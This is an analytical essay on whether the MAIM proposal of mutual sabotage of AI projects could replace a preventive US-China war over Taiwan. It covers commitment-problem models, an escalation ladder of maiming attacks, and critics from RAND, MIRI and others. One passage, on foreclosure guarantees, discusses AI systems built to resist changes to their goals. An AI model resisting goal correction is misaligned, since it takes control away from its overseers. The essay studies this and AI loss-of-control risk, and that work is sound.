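# Whether mutual AI sabotage threats could substitute for preventive war over Taiwan

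## Why a race for advanced AI could create pressure for war over Taiwan

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and some strategists expect that whichever first builds much more powerful systems will be able to dominate the other. Leaders who expect a rival to get there first have a reason to attack while they still can. Such an attack could target Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims, because factories there make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Since 2025, several writers have discussed a possible substitute for such a war. The idea is that if each government can credibly threaten to disable the other's most dangerous AI projects, neither needs a large war to escape domination.

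There are two views on whether sabotage threats would help Taiwan. The substitution claim is that they would replace a war, because a government that can set back a rival's AI project by a limited option, meaning one that stops short of large-scale war, gains little by invading Taiwan for the same purpose. The added-trigger objection is that sabotage could itself start a war, since it is an attack on another great power that may hit back, and that it leaves China's older reasons for wanting Taiwan unchanged. Few authors argue either view about Taiwan in particular. Most of the debate concerns data centres and AI laboratories, and applying it to Taiwan usually requires an inference.

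Both answers depend on the assumption that an AI race creates pressure for war, and the reasoning behind that assumption is much older than AI.

### Preventive war and the commitment problem

A state starts a preventive war to stop a rival from becoming much stronger later. It pre-empts when its leaders believe the rival is about to attack. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, compares pre-emption to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. In his account, leaders who start a preventive war need not expect an attack; they fear the peace they will have to accept once the rival is stronger. He gives the war over Kuwait as an example. Nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States, but Iraq would have had great leverage over the country if it had dominated the oil market.

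Writers on AI often confuse preventive war with pre-emptive war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses "pre-emptive war" to mean preventive war. The difference matters here because a state considering preventive war still has time to negotiate, so one has to explain why it would fight instead.

Fearon starts from the premise that war is wasteful. Suppose two states dispute something worth $100, each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war, and the war would cost each of them $20. Fighting is then worth $30 to each side (half of $100, less $20), and any split that gives both more than $30 is better than fighting. Such deals exist even when one state is much more likely to win, provided the states can divide what they are fighting over and do not enjoy gambling. A change in the balance of power therefore cannot explain a war by itself,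 because the rising state should be willing to offer its rival enough to avoid one.

A deal that both sides prefer to war may fail because a rising state cannot bind itself not to exploit its future strength. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) models this commitment problem simply enough to illustrate with made-up numbers. Two states share a benefit worth 100 a year. A war would settle the division for good but destroy a fifth of the benefit, leaving the winner 80 a year. The declining state has an even chance of winning this year, but only a one in ten chance from next year on.

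- If it fights now, it can expect half of 80, or 40 a year.
- If it waits, the rising state can offer it at most the whole 100 this year. From next year the rising state could expect 72 a year from a war (nine-tenths of 80) and will not settle for less, which leaves the declining state at most 28 a year.

Both paths yield a total of 240 over the first six years, and after that the total from fighting is higher. The rising state would be willing to promise its rival 45 a year, which would leave both better off than a war. But nothing would hold it to that promise next year, and both sides already know this. The problem arises even though neither side is misinformed or unusually greedy.

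Powell also derives how large the change must be to cause war. If both states care enough about the future, war follows when Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the change in the probability of victory and *d* is the share of the benefit that a war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the benefit, the probability must change by more than 25 percentage points, and if it destroys half, no change is large enough. The change also has to come within a single round of bargaining. If it is spread over many rounds, the rising state can keep making concessions to its rival as it goes.

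The usual historical example is Germany in 1914. Levy writes that German military leaders were confident they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they would be unable to beat Russia and France together. Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making. He also cautions that German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so the preventive logic probably made them more willing to risk a war but did not cause one by itself. Levy prefers to call prevention a strategy rather than a type of war, partly because the label "preventive war" raises the question of how strong the motive must be before the label applies. The same question arises with Taiwan, where any AI motive would add to a much older political one.

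### Why AI might shift power abruptly

Differences in economic growth usually shift the balance of power slowly, but some writers expect AI to shift it within months or a few years. Their argument involves two thresholds, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. AI could move quickly from the first threshold to the second if AI systems take over AI research entirely and design their own successors, a process the paper calls an intelligence recursion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the large role of coding agents in AI engineering as arguably an early stage of this process.

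The recursion matters to strategists because it could turn a small lead into an enormous one. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that American and Chinese AI may be only months apart, but argue that whoever starts a recursion first could leave the other far behind. The lead could eventually become a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep that position. Such a state might, for instance, find an enemy's missile submarines or build an impenetrable missile defence. In Powell's terms, this would be about as large and fast a shift in power as possible.

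A decisive advantage in AI would also make the commitment problem about as bad as it could be. A state that breaks a treaty ordinarily loses trade and allies. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that, by definition, nobody could impose such penalties on a state with a decisive advantage. The post adds that accepting a rival's superintelligence would be far better than risking a nuclear war if the rival could guarantee to leave other countries alone and share the wealth.

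*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) identifies two obstacles to the United States guaranteeing that it would not abuse a decisive advantage from AI. Penalties for breaking the guarantee that look heavy today may be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. Leaders and their aims also change, so good intentions now are weak evidence of what a government would do with overwhelming power. Patell and Guest still think a modest amount of reassurance might be enough to keep adversaries from attacking, because in practice adversaries would be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States was about to get one, and whether it would abuse it.

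Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that a decisive advantage is possible, since the leading state would have to reduce the damage from nuclear retaliation to a level it could bear. But preventive pressure, the incentive to attack because a rival's power is expected to grow, depends on what leaders believe. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to expect restraint here too, because politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not end the rival's programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. They also point out that American leaders risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis to stop an adverse change. They think leaders would be most likely to take that risk again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of this debate, Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that Chinese leaders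 would expect a near-total loss of power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. This is one analyst's judgement, and leaders who expected such a loss might still not go to war to prevent it.

### How the pressure could reach Taiwan

China claims Taiwan, and the United States might fight to defend it. TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) also makes nearly all of the most powerful AI chips on the island (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025, *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*). Rendall and colleagues say that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to lead to war.

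China might go to war to deny chips to the United States. American companies depend on chips made in Taiwan, while American export controls keep the best of those chips from China. If Chinese leaders concluded that the United States was about to gain an insurmountable lead in AI, they could slow its progress by seizing the island or stopping its exports. China would then be the declining state in Powell's model, but only in AI. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick report that the military balance across the strait has been shifting towards China, which by itself would be a reason to wait. They expect Beijing's main consideration to be politics, above all the Communist Party's commitment to unification, rather than AI. They also consider it debatable whether Xi Jinping believes that AGI is near.

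The race could give American leaders two reasons to fight. One is to protect a lead that depends on Taiwanese chips, which gives them a further reason to defend the island if China attacks it. The other is to stop a Chinese project that seems about to overtake their own. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, has said that neither country can risk the other developing a decisive advantage. But an American attack to stop a Chinese project would presumably target facilities in mainland China, and would involve Taiwan only if the fighting spread. Starting a preventive war over Taiwan is therefore mainly a Chinese decision, so a substitute for that war would have to satisfy Chinese leaders.

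### What the substitution claim needs

Hendrycks and Khoja come closest to stating the claim. They write that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Turned round, this means that the hope of disruption helps to keep such countries from war. They say this in defence of MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction), the 2025 proposal for deterrence by mutual sabotage, and do not mention Taiwan. To carry the argument over to the island, one needs four conditions to hold together:

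1. Fear of a rival's AI lead creates real pressure for a large preventive war.
2. A limited option works, in that it sets the rival's project back far enough to relieve the pressure.
3. The limited option stays limited.
4. The state that would otherwise move on Taiwan has that option.

Some theory supports the idea that limited attacks can relieve the pressure for war. Political scientists call low-level military operations "hassling," and Schram (2021), in *Hassling*, treats them as a way for states to avoid a preventive war. In Powell's terms, hassling that slows a rival's growth reduces the coming shift in power, perhaps enough for the hassling state to tolerate it. Liu (2021), in *Hassling as Money Burning*, argues that two states may keep hassling even when both want to stop permanently, because a rising power's promises aren't credible if no one hassles it. Schram and Yoder, in *Putting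 Yourself Out There*, similarly argue that limited conflict can prevent a larger one and even help adversaries trust each other.

An earlier model, in Schram's *When Deterrence Fails* (2020), suggests the opposite. A state facing a rising rival can accept the rise, go to war or hassle, and only that state knows how good it is at hassling. The rival has to guess how fast it can grow without provoking a response. Schram finds that a better capacity for hassling can then make things worse, because of how the rival reacts. AI sabotage depends on secrecy for much of its effect, since a government that revealed how it would disable a data centre would help the other side protect it. This model may therefore fit AI sabotage better than the more hopeful ones do.

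Whether sabotage would stay limited depends on how the victim responds. Delaney describes how Chinese attacks on American AI projects could lead to a negotiated joint slowdown or to nuclear war. He estimates a chance of about 60% that the United States would back down if China feared disempowerment and acted on that fear. He also remarks that Chinese attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if fighting had already broken out over Taiwan. In that case, sabotage could not substitute for a war over Taiwan, because the war would already have begun.

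Talk of "mutual" sabotage assumes that both sides are capable of it. If American agencies could cripple Chinese AI projects but China could not do the same in return, Chinese leaders would have at least as much reason as before to target the chip supply. Hendrycks and Khoja list the fragile supply chain for AI hardware among the weak points that make sabotage feasible, and say that powerful states could block it for months or years. That chain runs through Taiwan. If China had no better way to slow American AI, its option for limited sabotage might be a blockade of the island.

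## The 2025 proposal for deterrence by mutual sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed MAIM in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that studies risks from AI. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data. They wanted to replace a 2024 proposal that the United States build superintelligence in a new "Manhattan Project" and then tell other countries what to do. Hendrycks explained his objections to that plan in an interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). He argued that the United States could no longer count on a large lead over China. It also could not hide the project, since satellites would pick out the data centre and people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared. Rivals would therefore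 have time to react, and he expected them to.

### Why a rival would sabotage the project

According to the case for MAIM, a rival close to superintelligence would threaten a government's survival whether or not the rival could control the system. Losing control would endanger everyone, and a rival that kept control could use the system against everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect the government to try to stop the project even if it trusts the rival's intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja add that allies would also have grave concerns about an intelligence recursion, because a loss of control would threaten them.

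In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks says he expects sabotage over AI systems that could upset the nuclear balance, and over a recursion that could produce such systems within about a year. Many other dangerous kinds of AI would not provoke sabotage. He says AI with expert skill in virology, for example, mainly helps terrorists, so great powers would rather cooperate to keep terrorists from getting it.

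Leaders also have to notice the danger in time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to doubts about this by pointing out that intelligence agencies can start work without a theory of superintelligence, because their job already includes spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it. They also assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the stakes as American ones. I think the first point holds even without this assumption, since an agency can prepare an attack for years without any leader deciding to order it.

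The remaining premise is that AI projects are easy to disrupt. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax. They argue that fixing these weaknesses would take a state a lot of time and effort and slow it down in the AI race.

If this is right, a government planning a bid for dominance should expect rivals to disable the project before it succeeds, and so has little reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM already describes the situation of the AI superpowers, and they deny advocating attacks. In the interview two weeks later, Hendrycks was more cautious, saying that he was describing where the world might end up and that he did not think the idea had China's attention yet. The difference matters because vulnerability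 deters a government only if it expects the sabotage, and in 2025 there was little sign that either superpower did.

### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder ranks hostile acts from least to most severe, which helps governments signal their intentions and keep a conflict limited. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder with five rungs for AI. They use the term "maiming attack" for any attack that aims to disable a rival's AI project.

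1. Through espionage, a government finds out what its rival is building and how close it is to finishing. This damages nothing, and great powers already spy on each other constantly.
2. In covert sabotage, insiders or hackers do quiet damage, so that the project underperforms and its builders may not realise that anyone has interfered.
3. In an overt cyberattack, the disruption is obvious and the builders know that it was deliberate.
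4. In a kinetic attack, the attacker uses physical force against a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think some leaders might consider this, but that they would probably not need it.
5. In broader hostilities, the attacker threatens assets that have nothing to do with AI, or climbs the ladders that already exist for conventional and nuclear conflict.

The first four rungs are limited options in the sense that matters for Taiwan, although a missile strike on another great power's territory is limited only if the victim treats it that way. The fifth rung is not limited. It would include a Chinese invasion of Taiwan to cut off American chips, which is the war that sabotage is supposed to replace.

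Hendrycks and Khoja see the ladder partly as a means of communication. A worried government starts with mild interference to show its discomfort, and says which activities would bring a harsher response. The rival then has a reason to choose less threatening research methods, or must spend money on protection that it could have spent on AI. If it keeps hardening its project and refuses to negotiate, its intentions become clearer, and other governments could justifiably consider "sober next steps". The essay leaves these steps vague, but they presumably involve more force, since the government has already tried the milder rungs.

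### Measures to keep sabotage limited

Hendrycks and colleagues think governments would have to maintain this arrangement deliberately, as they did with nuclear deterrence. Their most basic recommendation is to make the escalation ladder common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on an AI project for the start of a general war. Hendrycks and Khoja say an intelligence recursion would clearly warrant disruption. They would leave other red lines ambiguous at first and let governments clarify them in talks. They think a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act.

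They also recommend building large data centres far from cities. This follows the nuclear doctrine of city avoidance, under which each side aimed its weapons at the other's military bases instead of its population. An attack on a remote data centre would kill fewer people and disrupt daily life less, which should make it easier for the victim to respond with restraint.

Transparency would help governments tell a threatening project from a data centre that runs chatbots. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest checking where AI chips are and conducting AI-assisted inspections of data centres. They expect the threat of sabotage to create demand for these measures, which states would otherwise be slow to accept. Inspections could then replace much of the espionage.

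*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that this would go smoothly. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors could determine whether a tremor was an earthquake or an underground test, but they could also spy. The two sides agreed on a treaty that left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors. Daley expects the same difficulty with AI, because access that reassures a rival can also expose secrets. Better analytical tools would make the problem worse, since inspectors could infer more from the same records.

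Daley's more serious point is that a government expecting a durable and decisive lead would have no incentive to join an agreement to declare large AI training runs in advance, because the warning would help its rival. He thinks the United States and China might both accept such an agreement if neither expected a small lead to last, but MAIM is meant for exactly the situation in which a government expects a decisive one. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that deterrence can pressure reluctant states into cooperating. That may be true, but the inspections would then depend on a credible threat of sabotage and could not replace it at the outset.

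The last and oddest measure is for states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Hendrycks says in the interview that securing American laboratories against a superpower would take many years and damage their competitiveness, partly because so many of their researchers are Chinese nationals. He also thinks it would make the situation less stable. He compares the alternative to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let one another inspect their territory from the air. But he also wants to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, so laboratories would need security that stops criminals but not a foreign intelligence service. I doubt many companies could aim for this level of security, though they might well end up with it by default.

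### How this differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction, or MAD, in which neither side launches a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return. MAD therefore requires weapons that survive the attack and some confidence about who launched it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM requires neither. Rivals act before the project succeeds, and the prospect of spending a fortune on a system that will not work deters the builder, whether or not it could later prove who broke the system. Deterrence theorists call this deterrence by denial, as opposed to deterrence by punishment. The original paper is less clear on this point, as its conclusion refers to a "retaliatory response" to a bid for dominance.

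Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which shows how much more violent MAIM could be than MAD. MAD fails if there is a single nuclear attack, but under MAIM governments may have to carry out some sabotage to show that they are able and willing to do it. Critics object that this sabotage could itself start a war.

I think the claim that MAIM works without attribution is also in some tension with using the ladder to send messages. If sabotage looks like an accident, it may delay a project, but the builders won't learn that they have crossed a line. To communicate that, the attacker has to let them know that an attack took place and roughly why, which also gives them someone to retaliate against. Overt sabotage is therefore better than covert sabotage for bargaining but worse for delaying a project.

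The two regimes also differ in how long they should last. MAD has held for decades, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM will hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also predicts that a deterrence regime will probably be temporary, because hardware and algorithms will keep improving. If powerful AI comes to need fewer chips, rivals will find it harder to locate and disable. China might then forgo a war over Taiwan only for as long as it is confident that sabotage would work.

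### The claim that sabotage could replace preventive war

Hendrycks and Khoja published their essay in September 2025 as a response to critics. When sharing it, Khoja said it perhaps makes the case for AI deterrence better than the original paper. The essay contains the clearest version of the substitution claim, which is that countries such as Russia might choose preventive war if they lost hope of disruption. This claim appears in a passage about an AI race without agreed rules. Governments would see little of each other's progress and might face sudden breakthroughs, so they could attack too early or by mistake.

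The essay ends by arguing that MAIM keeps rival projects "visible and vulnerable", whereas a secretive and heavily protected race would invite panic and uncontrolled escalation. A government that can see a threatening project and knows it could still stop the project has less need to go to war today.

The earlier numerical example of the commitment problem shows why this could work. In that example, the declining state did better by fighting at once because its chance of winning was about to fall from five in ten to one in ten. If sabotage kept that chance at four in ten, the rising state could expect 48 a year from a war (six-tenths of 80) and could offer the declining state up to 52 to avoid one. The declining state can expect only 40 a year from fighting now, so it should wait. This holds even if sabotage doesn't stop the rising state's project, as long as it keeps the fall in the declining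 state's chances below 25 percentage points and costs less than it saves.

The example also shows that the claim is demanding, because the declining state must believe today that it will still be able to sabotage the project next year. If its leaders think the rival is about to move its data centres underground or close the gaps in its security, they face the original problem again, and also worry that they are running out of time to use sabotage instead of war. The advice against hardening rests on this logic, which few security officials would find natural because it implies that better protection for American AI could make a war more likely.

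I would not put much weight on the claim as evidence about what governments will do, because it is one sentence about a hypothetical case and Hendrycks and Khoja hedge it with "might". Hendrycks and colleagues also cite a precedent for preventive action: the United States considered stopping China's nuclear weapons program in the 1960s. But the fact that it considered such action is not evidence that a limited attack can replace a war.

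Russia is also a poor stand-in for China. Its AI programme is weak, so it would have few ways to respond to an American lead except theft, disruption or war. China can also try to catch up by itself, and Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that China and the United States were roughly level in most respects other than chips. Chinese leaders therefore have less reason to consider a desperate war. They also have more to lose from a system in which everyone's projects are open to sabotage, which could make them more cautious about starting it.

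### What the authors say about Taiwan

Hendrycks and colleagues discuss Taiwan in the part of their paper on economic competitiveness. A Chinese invasion could cut off American supplies of AI chips, so they recommend making more chips in the United States. They do not present MAIM as a way to prevent an invasion.

In the interview, Hendrycks adds that more than 90% of the value added in the AI chip supply chain comes from Western allied countries, but that the chain ends in Taiwan. If China invaded or blockaded the island, he says, "there goes the U.S.'s compute advantage" (compute is the computing power used to train and run AI). He cites forecasts that put the chance of an invasion this decade at 20% or more, and says the United States is sleepwalking into a clear loss. He also complains that much of the money from the CHIPS Act, the American subsidy programme for semiconductors, went to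 Intel, which in his view does not make serious AI chips. He again recommends a more secure supply chain, perhaps with factories in other allied countries.

Hendrycks and colleagues include the factories that make AI chips among the possible targets of covert sabotage, but they do not connect this to Taiwan. Given where TSMC's plants are, covert action against America's chip supply would probably take place on Taiwanese soil. It would then also harm Taiwan, a third party that is not running a superintelligence project and whose defence the United States might regard as its own concern.

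The paper, the September essay and the interview contain no explicit claim that the ability to sabotage AI projects would spare Taiwan. That is an inference from what Hendrycks and Khoja say about preventive war in general, and their work also supports the opposite inference. If losing Taiwan would end America's main advantage in AI, as Hendrycks says, then attacking the island is one of the most effective ways for China to set back an American project, and a government moving up the escalation ladder would eventually consider it.

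The recommendation to make chips at home is in tension with the rest of MAIM. American factories would reduce what China could gain in the AI race by attacking Taiwan, but they would also remove one of the weak points that keep American AI vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues could reasonably reply that China could still attack the data centres. That reply works only if China's remaining options for sabotage would cause enough delay without an attack on the chip supply.

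### Whether reassurance could remove the need for sabotage

Sabotage would matter less if the leading country could convince its rivals that it would not abuse superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja quickly dismiss this, saying that American assurances would not reassure Russia. Patell and Guest object that the two do not consider whether the United States could work to earn that trust. Patell and Guest's own study examines American promises to adversaries, the kind of promise that matters most for Taiwan.

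The United States could try what international relations scholars call costly signals, which are promises or gestures that would be damaging to a government with bad intentions. Patell and Guest use a simple model to show why most of them fail here. Take a government that is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage and may be either restrained or aggressive. Its rival cannot tell which it is, and can either start a war now or trust it. Suppose an aggressive government would value dominance at 100 and lose 10 in reputation by breaking a public promise of restraint. Breaking the promise would still gain it 90, so it would make the promise to avoid a war and dominate its rival later. A restrained government would make the same promise, so the rival learns nothing from it.

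The promise is credible only if *m* ≥ *V*, where *m* is the penalty for breaking it and *V* is what an aggressive government would gain from dominance. A large shift in power greatly raises *V* and lowers *m*, for the reasons given earlier. American voters also may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

Spending money up front works even less well. If a government pays 10 to show good intentions, that money is gone whether or not it later turns aggressive, and dominance is still worth another 100. An aggressive government would also gain more from avoiding the war, so it would be willing to pay. A commitment to pay fixed costs in future has the same problems.

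Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a government backing its promise with assets that it keeps if it behaves well. The United States could put a large share of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely. If it attacked an adversary, the host could seize or destroy them. The United States might be strong enough by then to take the chips back by force, but it would at least have to deal with the host and the adversary at the same time. Nobody knows how many chips would be enough, and Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to anything like this today.

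A more radical approach is to make domination impossible, through what Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees. The United States might build AI systems that lack the skills to design decisive weapons, or that refuse to help with them no matter who asks. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how controls built into AI hardware could support such guarantees, for example that a state's AI will not undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. Patell and Guest note that the hardware might still take several years to develop.

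A foreclosure guarantee would reassure a rival completely if the rival believed it, but there are several reasons why it might not:

- Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably.
- The rival would have to be sure that no secret system existed, and this could require invasive tracking of computing power across the United States.
- AI that does ordinary scientific research could produce inventions with military uses, even if it refused to work on weapons.
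- A system that respects the guarantee might help to build a successor that does not.

These problems also get worse as the expected shift in power grows. A rival could tolerate some cheating if superintelligence brings only a modest advantage. But if the advantage is decisive, one undeclared system could be enough to gain it, and a guarantee would have to cover almost everything AI might invent.

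The proposed solution to the last problem is for each system to refuse to help build any successor that lacks the guarantee. But this would mean making AI systems resist changes to their goals, and researchers often regard the ability to change those goals as necessary for preventing accidents. A measure that reassured China about American intentions could thus make the United States more likely to lose control of its AI. Under MAIM, rivals would be expected to attack over that danger too, and promises of restraint do not reduce it even when everyone believes them.

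Hendrycks and Khoja are roughly right about the hardest case, in which a rival is sure that the United States both will gain a decisive advantage and wants to abuse it, but they mistakenly treat this as the only case. Real adversaries would probably be less certain, and Patell and Guest add that a rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does. They suggest combining several modest measures, such as regular diplomacy, model rules that respect other countries' sovereignty and more power for Congress over the decision to strike first. I think these measures could plausibly make Chinese leaders somewhat less likely to gamble on a war. They would be most useful alongside the ability to disrupt a threatening project, since a government that can still act later needs less trust today.

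### Whether either government has adopted the idea

The authors have said little about MAIM since the September 2025 essay. Hendrycks edits the magazine AI Frontiers, and his author page there, *Dan Hendrycks*, lists his essays up to September 2026. None of the later titles concerns deterrence. In a TED talk earlier in 2025, Schmidt raised the possibility of a country bombing a rival's data centre and described people who see pre-emption as the only solution, according to Zero Hedge's *Bomb Data Center*. His remarks were closer to a warning about where the race could lead than to the managed arrangement in the paper.

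Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have taken a public position on deterrence by AI sabotage. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a former official's call for preparations to strike Chinese data centres, but this is not government policy. The closest thing to an official view comes from American and Chinese security experts whose dialogue helps to inform talks between the two governments. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes their worry that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a cyber operation, leaving leaders minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. The experts want both governments to prepare for such incidents. MAIM would need similar preparations, because a government that expects sabotage may be quicker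 to see an accident as an attack.

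## The objection that sabotage adds a way into war

Critics began responding to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) the month it was published, and Hendrycks and Khoja replied to several of them that September. The critics mostly ask whether MAIM would deter anyone and whether it would make war between the United States and China more likely. They rarely mention Taiwan, but their arguments matter there too, because if sabotage fails to deter and escalates, it could start the war it was supposed to replace.

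### Coercion, poor intelligence and the cost of giving in

In an early RAND critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. They argue that the state pursuing total dominance is the one being coercive, and that a threat to stop it preserves some balance of power. They concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to change as officials grasp the danger, and add that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

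This may settle who deserves the blame, but the risk of war depends on how the victim sees the attack. If Chinese sabotage disabled an American data centre tomorrow, few people in Washington would see it as self-defence. The reply therefore works only after norms have changed to accept such sabotage as self-defence, and an early attack would come before that.

The RAND critics also doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress could ever be good enough to justify an attack. Mazarr makes the same point in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and adds that there is no obvious threshold at which to strike. He and his colleagues expect each side to watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia", which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that governments would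 find it harder to observe each other's progress than the MAIM paper acknowledges.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, but they blame the race to superintelligence for this. They argue that frightened governments would be tempted to attack whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM, and that MAIM's rules would make mistakes less likely.

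Much of the disagreement is about what governments would do without MAIM. If they would sabotage each other anyway, rules for sabotage can only help. If they would mostly do nothing, a doctrine that has them prepare attacks on ambiguous evidence creates a new danger. Hendrycks and Khoja assume sabotage would happen anyway, while Mazarr thinks neither government currently expects the kind of sudden defeat that would provoke an attack.

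The most awkward RAND objection, from Rehman and colleagues, is that a state loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by having it sabotaged, since the programme is gone either way. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a government and sabotage would stop its project nine times out of ten. Halting gains the government nothing, while continuing gains it 10 on average, minus what it spends. The threat therefore deters it only if the project costs more than 10 or the sabotage also harms something besides the project.

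Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could still steer and slow a government determined to race, and they doubt that any state would make such a bid if it expected a robust response. But the response changes the sum above only if the target would lose more than the project itself. Harsher threats strengthen deterrence, but carrying them out gives the target more reason to retaliate.

Another of Mazarr's arguments fits less well with the rest. He thinks the threat lacks credibility because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. If leaders agreed, they would seldom attempt large-scale sabotage, so it could hardly cause many wars. The worry about escalation therefore applies mainly to leaders who overestimate what sabotage can do or are desperate enough to try it anyway.

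### Whether fear of retaliation would stop the saboteur

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a threat of sabotage may fail because the target can threaten something worse in return. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might then prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. A missile strike on a data centre would be even more dangerous for them than a cyberattack.

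Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, and find four of them missing from MAIM and the other three doubtful. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming and trace it to its source, whereas AI progress is gradual and partly hidden. Sabotage is also harder to attribute, since an attacker could use AI to imitate another country's methods, and the victim might then retaliate against the wrong country. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. If the United States blamed China for Russian sabotage, the two countries could end up in a crisis that neither had started.

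Hendrycks and Khoja answer the complaint that MAIM is unlike nuclear deterrence by pointing out that it depends on neither retaliation nor attribution, but they do not address what the victim would do next. They come closest when they defend ambiguous red lines. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where the line is. Hendrycks and Khoja take this as evidence that vague threats can deter. It supports Wildeford and Delaney equally well, because a threat that protects the power grid might also protect a data centre, and China would then lack the limited option, sabotage, that is supposed to make a larger war unnecessary.

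Wildeford and Delaney also question whether superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage. They wrote in 2025 that China was only about six months behind the United States, that it could probably steal any model it wanted, and that states could harden their nuclear forces against attack. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that an intelligence recursion could widen the gap. A comment beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that stealing a model is a kind of maiming attack, since it narrows the gap.

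Theft would be the mildest limited option because it destroys nothing. But Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power might keep it from competing even if it had the same models. Theft would therefore do little to reduce China's interest in Taiwan's chip supply.

### Unclear red lines and too little time

David Abecassis assesses MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a non-profit that wants governments to be able to halt the development of dangerous AI. Abecassis illustrates the conditions with Taiwan, where the United States tries to deter a Chinese invasion by threatening military intervention and severe economic harm. The implicit red line is the start of a large-scale attack.

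Governments would easily recognise an invasion, but no event in AI research is as unmistakable. A model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research, whatever its developers intended. Developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do, and a model can become considerably more capable after its initial training. A foreign intelligence service has to judge the purpose and likely capabilities of these models from a distance.

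Abecassis argues that the proposed solution is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A state could avoid this problem only by threatening assets with no clear link to dangerous AI. Abecassis also worries that an intelligence recursion could run too fast for anyone to detect it and respond.

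Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, and that inspections would let states agree on earlier red lines if it turned out to be faster. They do not think the lines need to be precise, since laws that use words like "reasonable" still constrain people. Delaney gives the example of NATO, which has never specified exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a member shoots it down, though Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that no member would shoot.

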